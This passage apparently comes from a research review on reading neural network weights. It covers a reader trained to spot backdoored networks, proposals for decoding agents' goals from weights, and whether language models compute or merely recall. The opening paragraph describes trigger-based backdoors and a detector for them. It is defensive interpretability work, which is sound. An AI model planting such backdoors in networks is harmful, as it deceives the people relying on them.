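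They then trained a reader to answer questions about networks with ten kinds of harmless defect and tested it on backdoors, which were absent from its training. A backdoor makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. Given a randomly chosen pair of networks, one backdoored and one clean, the reader rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the standard attack and 81% of the time for a mixture of four attacks, compared with 50% for guessing. A handmade statistic did as well on the standard attack but fell below chance on a fainter version, so varied training helped the reader with unfamiliar cases.

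### Labels from randomized settings

Training a reader requires thousands of networks with known answers, and generated environments can supply them because the experimenter chooses the settings. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used a compiler to turn many programs into transformer weights, then trained a model on the resulting pairs to translate weights back into programs. For agents, the nearest equivalent is Xu and Rivera's classifier of policies trained on randomly drawn rewards, but its labels recorded only how widely the reward was spread.

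A reader of goals could be trained and tested using the 24 coloured shapes from Brown and Young's mazes. An experimenter would train 10,000 agents, rewarding each for reaching one randomly chosen shape, and then train the reader to name that shape from the agent's weights. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 24. To test whether the reader generalizes, the experimenter could leave every agent rewarded for red crosses out of its training data, then check whether the reader can identify "red" and "cross" in those agents after training on agents rewarded for other red shapes and other crosses.

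Such a reader could still be wrong. Its labels would record the training reward, but an agent rewarded for red crosses may pursue anything red. It would be better to label each agent by its choices in levels where the possible goals lead to different behavior. The reader might also learn a shortcut, as Kabra and colleagues' reader did. For example, if some objects are harder to reach, it could identify the rewarded object from how far training had moved the agent's weights.

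The hardest problem is a network from outside the training family. A reader with 24 possible answers would have to choose one of them even if it were given a Sokoban network. A reader that answers in words would have more freedom, but Ahmed's satellite example shows how it might describe something unfamiliar as something it knows. The differences between the two games that Moulin and colleagues used suggest that even the useful signs in the weights can change. None of these researchers trained a reader to name an agent's goal, so it is unknown how serious these problems would be.

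### Reading or recall

The case that language models really read weights rests on answers they could not have memorized: the moves of randomly generated policies, the six holes that one network used, and the periods of counters in a newly built network.

The evidence for recall comes from how models interpret the numbers. They identified a satellite picture of trees as a frog and the asteroid game as Frogger. In Kundu's control tasks, the answer followed the network's shape in 47 of 56 attempts. Ahmed concludes that the model does simple arithmetic near a network's inputs and outputs, then takes the meaning from datasets it recalls.

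Both cases are largely right, because they concern different questions. The weights fully determine a policy's next move, but they don't record that output 4 stands for trees. Knowing what the inputs are can help show what an output stands for. Since Opus 5.5 knew that the inputs were pixels, it could in principle have traced output 4 back to the kinds of picture that activate it. Ahmed found no sign that it did so, but never ran the most direct test, which is to ask Opus 5.5 for the network's exact output on a given input.

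The results on Crayton's trained networks are harder to explain on either account. If all the weights matter, computing each move after the first takes about 1,000 multiplications, and checking even a two-state program takes about 4,000, but replies typically contained only several thousand tokens of reasoning. The model may have found a simpler structure in the weights, or done much of the arithmetic without writing it down. It could narrow the options by remembering famous policies, since tit-for-tat was among the targets, but it would still have to tell them apart.

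The progress between model versions is also unexplained. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave newer models some of the tasks on which Astra had done worst. Of 15 tasks that depended on unseen photographs, Astra had passed 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Choosing Astra's worst cases exaggerates the gap, but the result shows that most of these tasks could be solved with the same weights, code and limit on runs, so missing information was not why Astra failed them. Neither account identifies what the newer model does differently.
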